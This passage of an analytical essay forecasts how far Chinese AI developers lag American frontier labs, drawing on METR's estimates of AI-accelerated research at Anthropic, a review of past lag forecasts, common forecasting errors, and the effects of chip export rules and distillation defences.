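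tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide the Chinese developers' abilities in a similar way, into those that are homegrown and those derived from the United States. They argue that an official who is thinking of slowing American development should ask how large the gap would become afterwards, and that today's lag does not answer this. Gan's equation supports them. Two followers with the same six-month lag could need 6 months or 12 to catch a leader that stopped, depending on how much they rely on diffusion.

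### If AI speeds up the leader's research

Evidence that AI progress is accelerating also complicates the forecast. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

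The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may be pulling away from the others, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

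Whether a faster leader increases the lag in months depends on what limits the rival. If the rival mainly needs a fixed time to copy each advance and train a model, its lag stays at, say, six months while the gap in ability doubles. If the rival keeps improving at its old speed, the lag grows as well, but with a delay. The rival first has to work through the levels that the leader reached before speeding up. After that, if the leader is *s* times as fast as before,

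growth in lag = 1 − 1/*s* months per month

Suppose the leader doubled its speed in November 2025, when the rival was six months behind. The lag would have stayed at six months until May 2026, then grown by half a month each month to about nine and a half months by December. If the leader had instead sped up to 1.4 times its earlier pace, the lag would have reached eight months by December.

We can't yet distinguish these cases by measurement. In 2026, estimates of the lag ranged from two to ten months depending on the method, and that spread is larger than the effect itself. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October, which does not suggest the larger increase, but hacking is only one skill.

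A rival can also use AI in its research, including the same public models as the leader. The leader's advantage comes from its unreleased models and its larger supply of chips to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the gap in ability could then widen even if the ratio of computing power stayed the same.

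For now, a forecaster should expect a larger gap in ability and keep the central estimate of the lag the same, but extend the upper end of its range by two to four months. For the rich newcomer, the forecast for reaching a fixed target doesn't change, but a moving target would be further away. If the frontier rose 20 points a year instead of 14, it would be 30 points higher after 18 months instead of 21.

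### How past forecasts have done

Few public forecasts of lag are precise enough to score. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects predictions that turned out to be wrong, including a claim that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete on artificial general intelligence. Claims like that gave no date or number of months, so we can learn little from them about the size of a typical error. The list also includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong.

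*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made a more specific forecast, placing its fictional leading Chinese developer about six months behind the best American one in mid-2026. This was a good forecast, since CAISI measured gaps of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring and six for GLM-5.2 in summer. But repeating Epoch AI's seven-month average for Chinese models since 2023 would have done about as well. The scenario was less accurate about the leader's speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

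In July 2026, scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which came out on 7 April. Epoch AI had not scored Mythos Preview, so scaling01 used Anthropic's figures to estimate its score at 161 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had about 155.5. At Moonshot's trend of 13.8 points a year, closing the 5.5-point gap would take a little under five months, until December.

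| Who would match Mythos Preview | Central date | 90% interval | Months after its release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April | 8.8 |
| Any Chinese developer | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June | 11 |

These dates contradict one another, because if Moonshot AI catches up in December, the date for Chinese developers as a whole can't be as late as March. They conflict because scaling01 fitted separate lines to different sets of models, and the discrepancy gives a fair idea of how far such trend lines can be trusted. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same approach has Moonshot AI overtaking Anthropic in February 2027, while on Epoch AI's index Chinese models never catch up.

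The forecasts can't be scored yet, but the news since July supports the later dates. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that new American limits on computing could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

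Two other forecasts remain open. Nothing so far clearly contradicts Epoch AI's view that the gap is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029. The forecast Ahmed reported, a lag of up to nine months, will be easy to meet because some methods already give that figure. A forecast is easier to score if it specifies the index, the two sides, the date and an 80% range. Over many forecasts, about eight in ten of those ranges should contain the result.

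### Common errors

| Error | How it shows itself |
| --- | --- |
| Treating a lag as a rebuild time | The forecast gives a newcomer with no team four to eight months |
| Adding up medians | The total equals the sum of the tasks, and no task ever waits for a late one |
| Starting the clock late | The project is said to have taken nine months, but its leaders arrived a year before the release |
| Leaving out failure | The chance of success climbs to 100% if one waits long enough |
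| Counting a shortcut twice | Someone subtracts months for distillation from a measured lag, or from a case that already used it |
| Taking one good score for a pipeline | The rival has never released a second, better model |
| Mixing fixed and moving targets | The rival "catches up" with a model that the leader has since replaced |
| Trusting one trend line | Another index, or two more models, moves the date by a year |

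The second and fourth errors make forecasts too short. They tend to occur together because both come from imagining the project going to plan.

### Events that should change the estimate

The forecaster should rerun the newcomer's simulation whenever a task finishes, using the task's actual duration. If the newcomer has a good base model after 12 months, only post-training and tests remain, and the median finish moves to about month 17. If it still has no experienced leaders after five months, everything else happens at least two months later. An abandoned pretraining run adds two to five months, and a second one is a reason to lower the estimated chance that the newcomer ever succeeds. If a developer near the frontier released its training software, data and environments, the estimated time the newcomer needs for those parts would shrink.

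For Chinese developers, the biggest recent change is an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times reports that it requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely. Between releases, a developer's lag grows by a month every month, so its average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to Moonshot AI's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. The effect on China's overall lag would be smaller if other developers released good models between Moonshot AI's, but the rule applies to them too.

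Better defences against distillation would also lengthen the lag. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources blames them for part of GLM-5.5's delay. A single late model is weak evidence, since large training projects are often late for other reasons. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says it performs as well as models about three to four times its size. If independent tests confirm that, the forecaster should put less weight on the delay. If GLM-5.5 and the next models from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all arrive late and further behind, the forecaster could reasonably add back most of the two to six months that distillation was estimated to save.

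Finally, a new estimate from METR could settle part of the argument about research speed. If the figure for all developers rises from 1.4 towards Anthropic's 1.9, rivals are speeding up too, and their lag in months should hold steady. If it stays at 1.4 while Anthropic's figure keeps rising, the forecaster should start adding months to the estimated lag.
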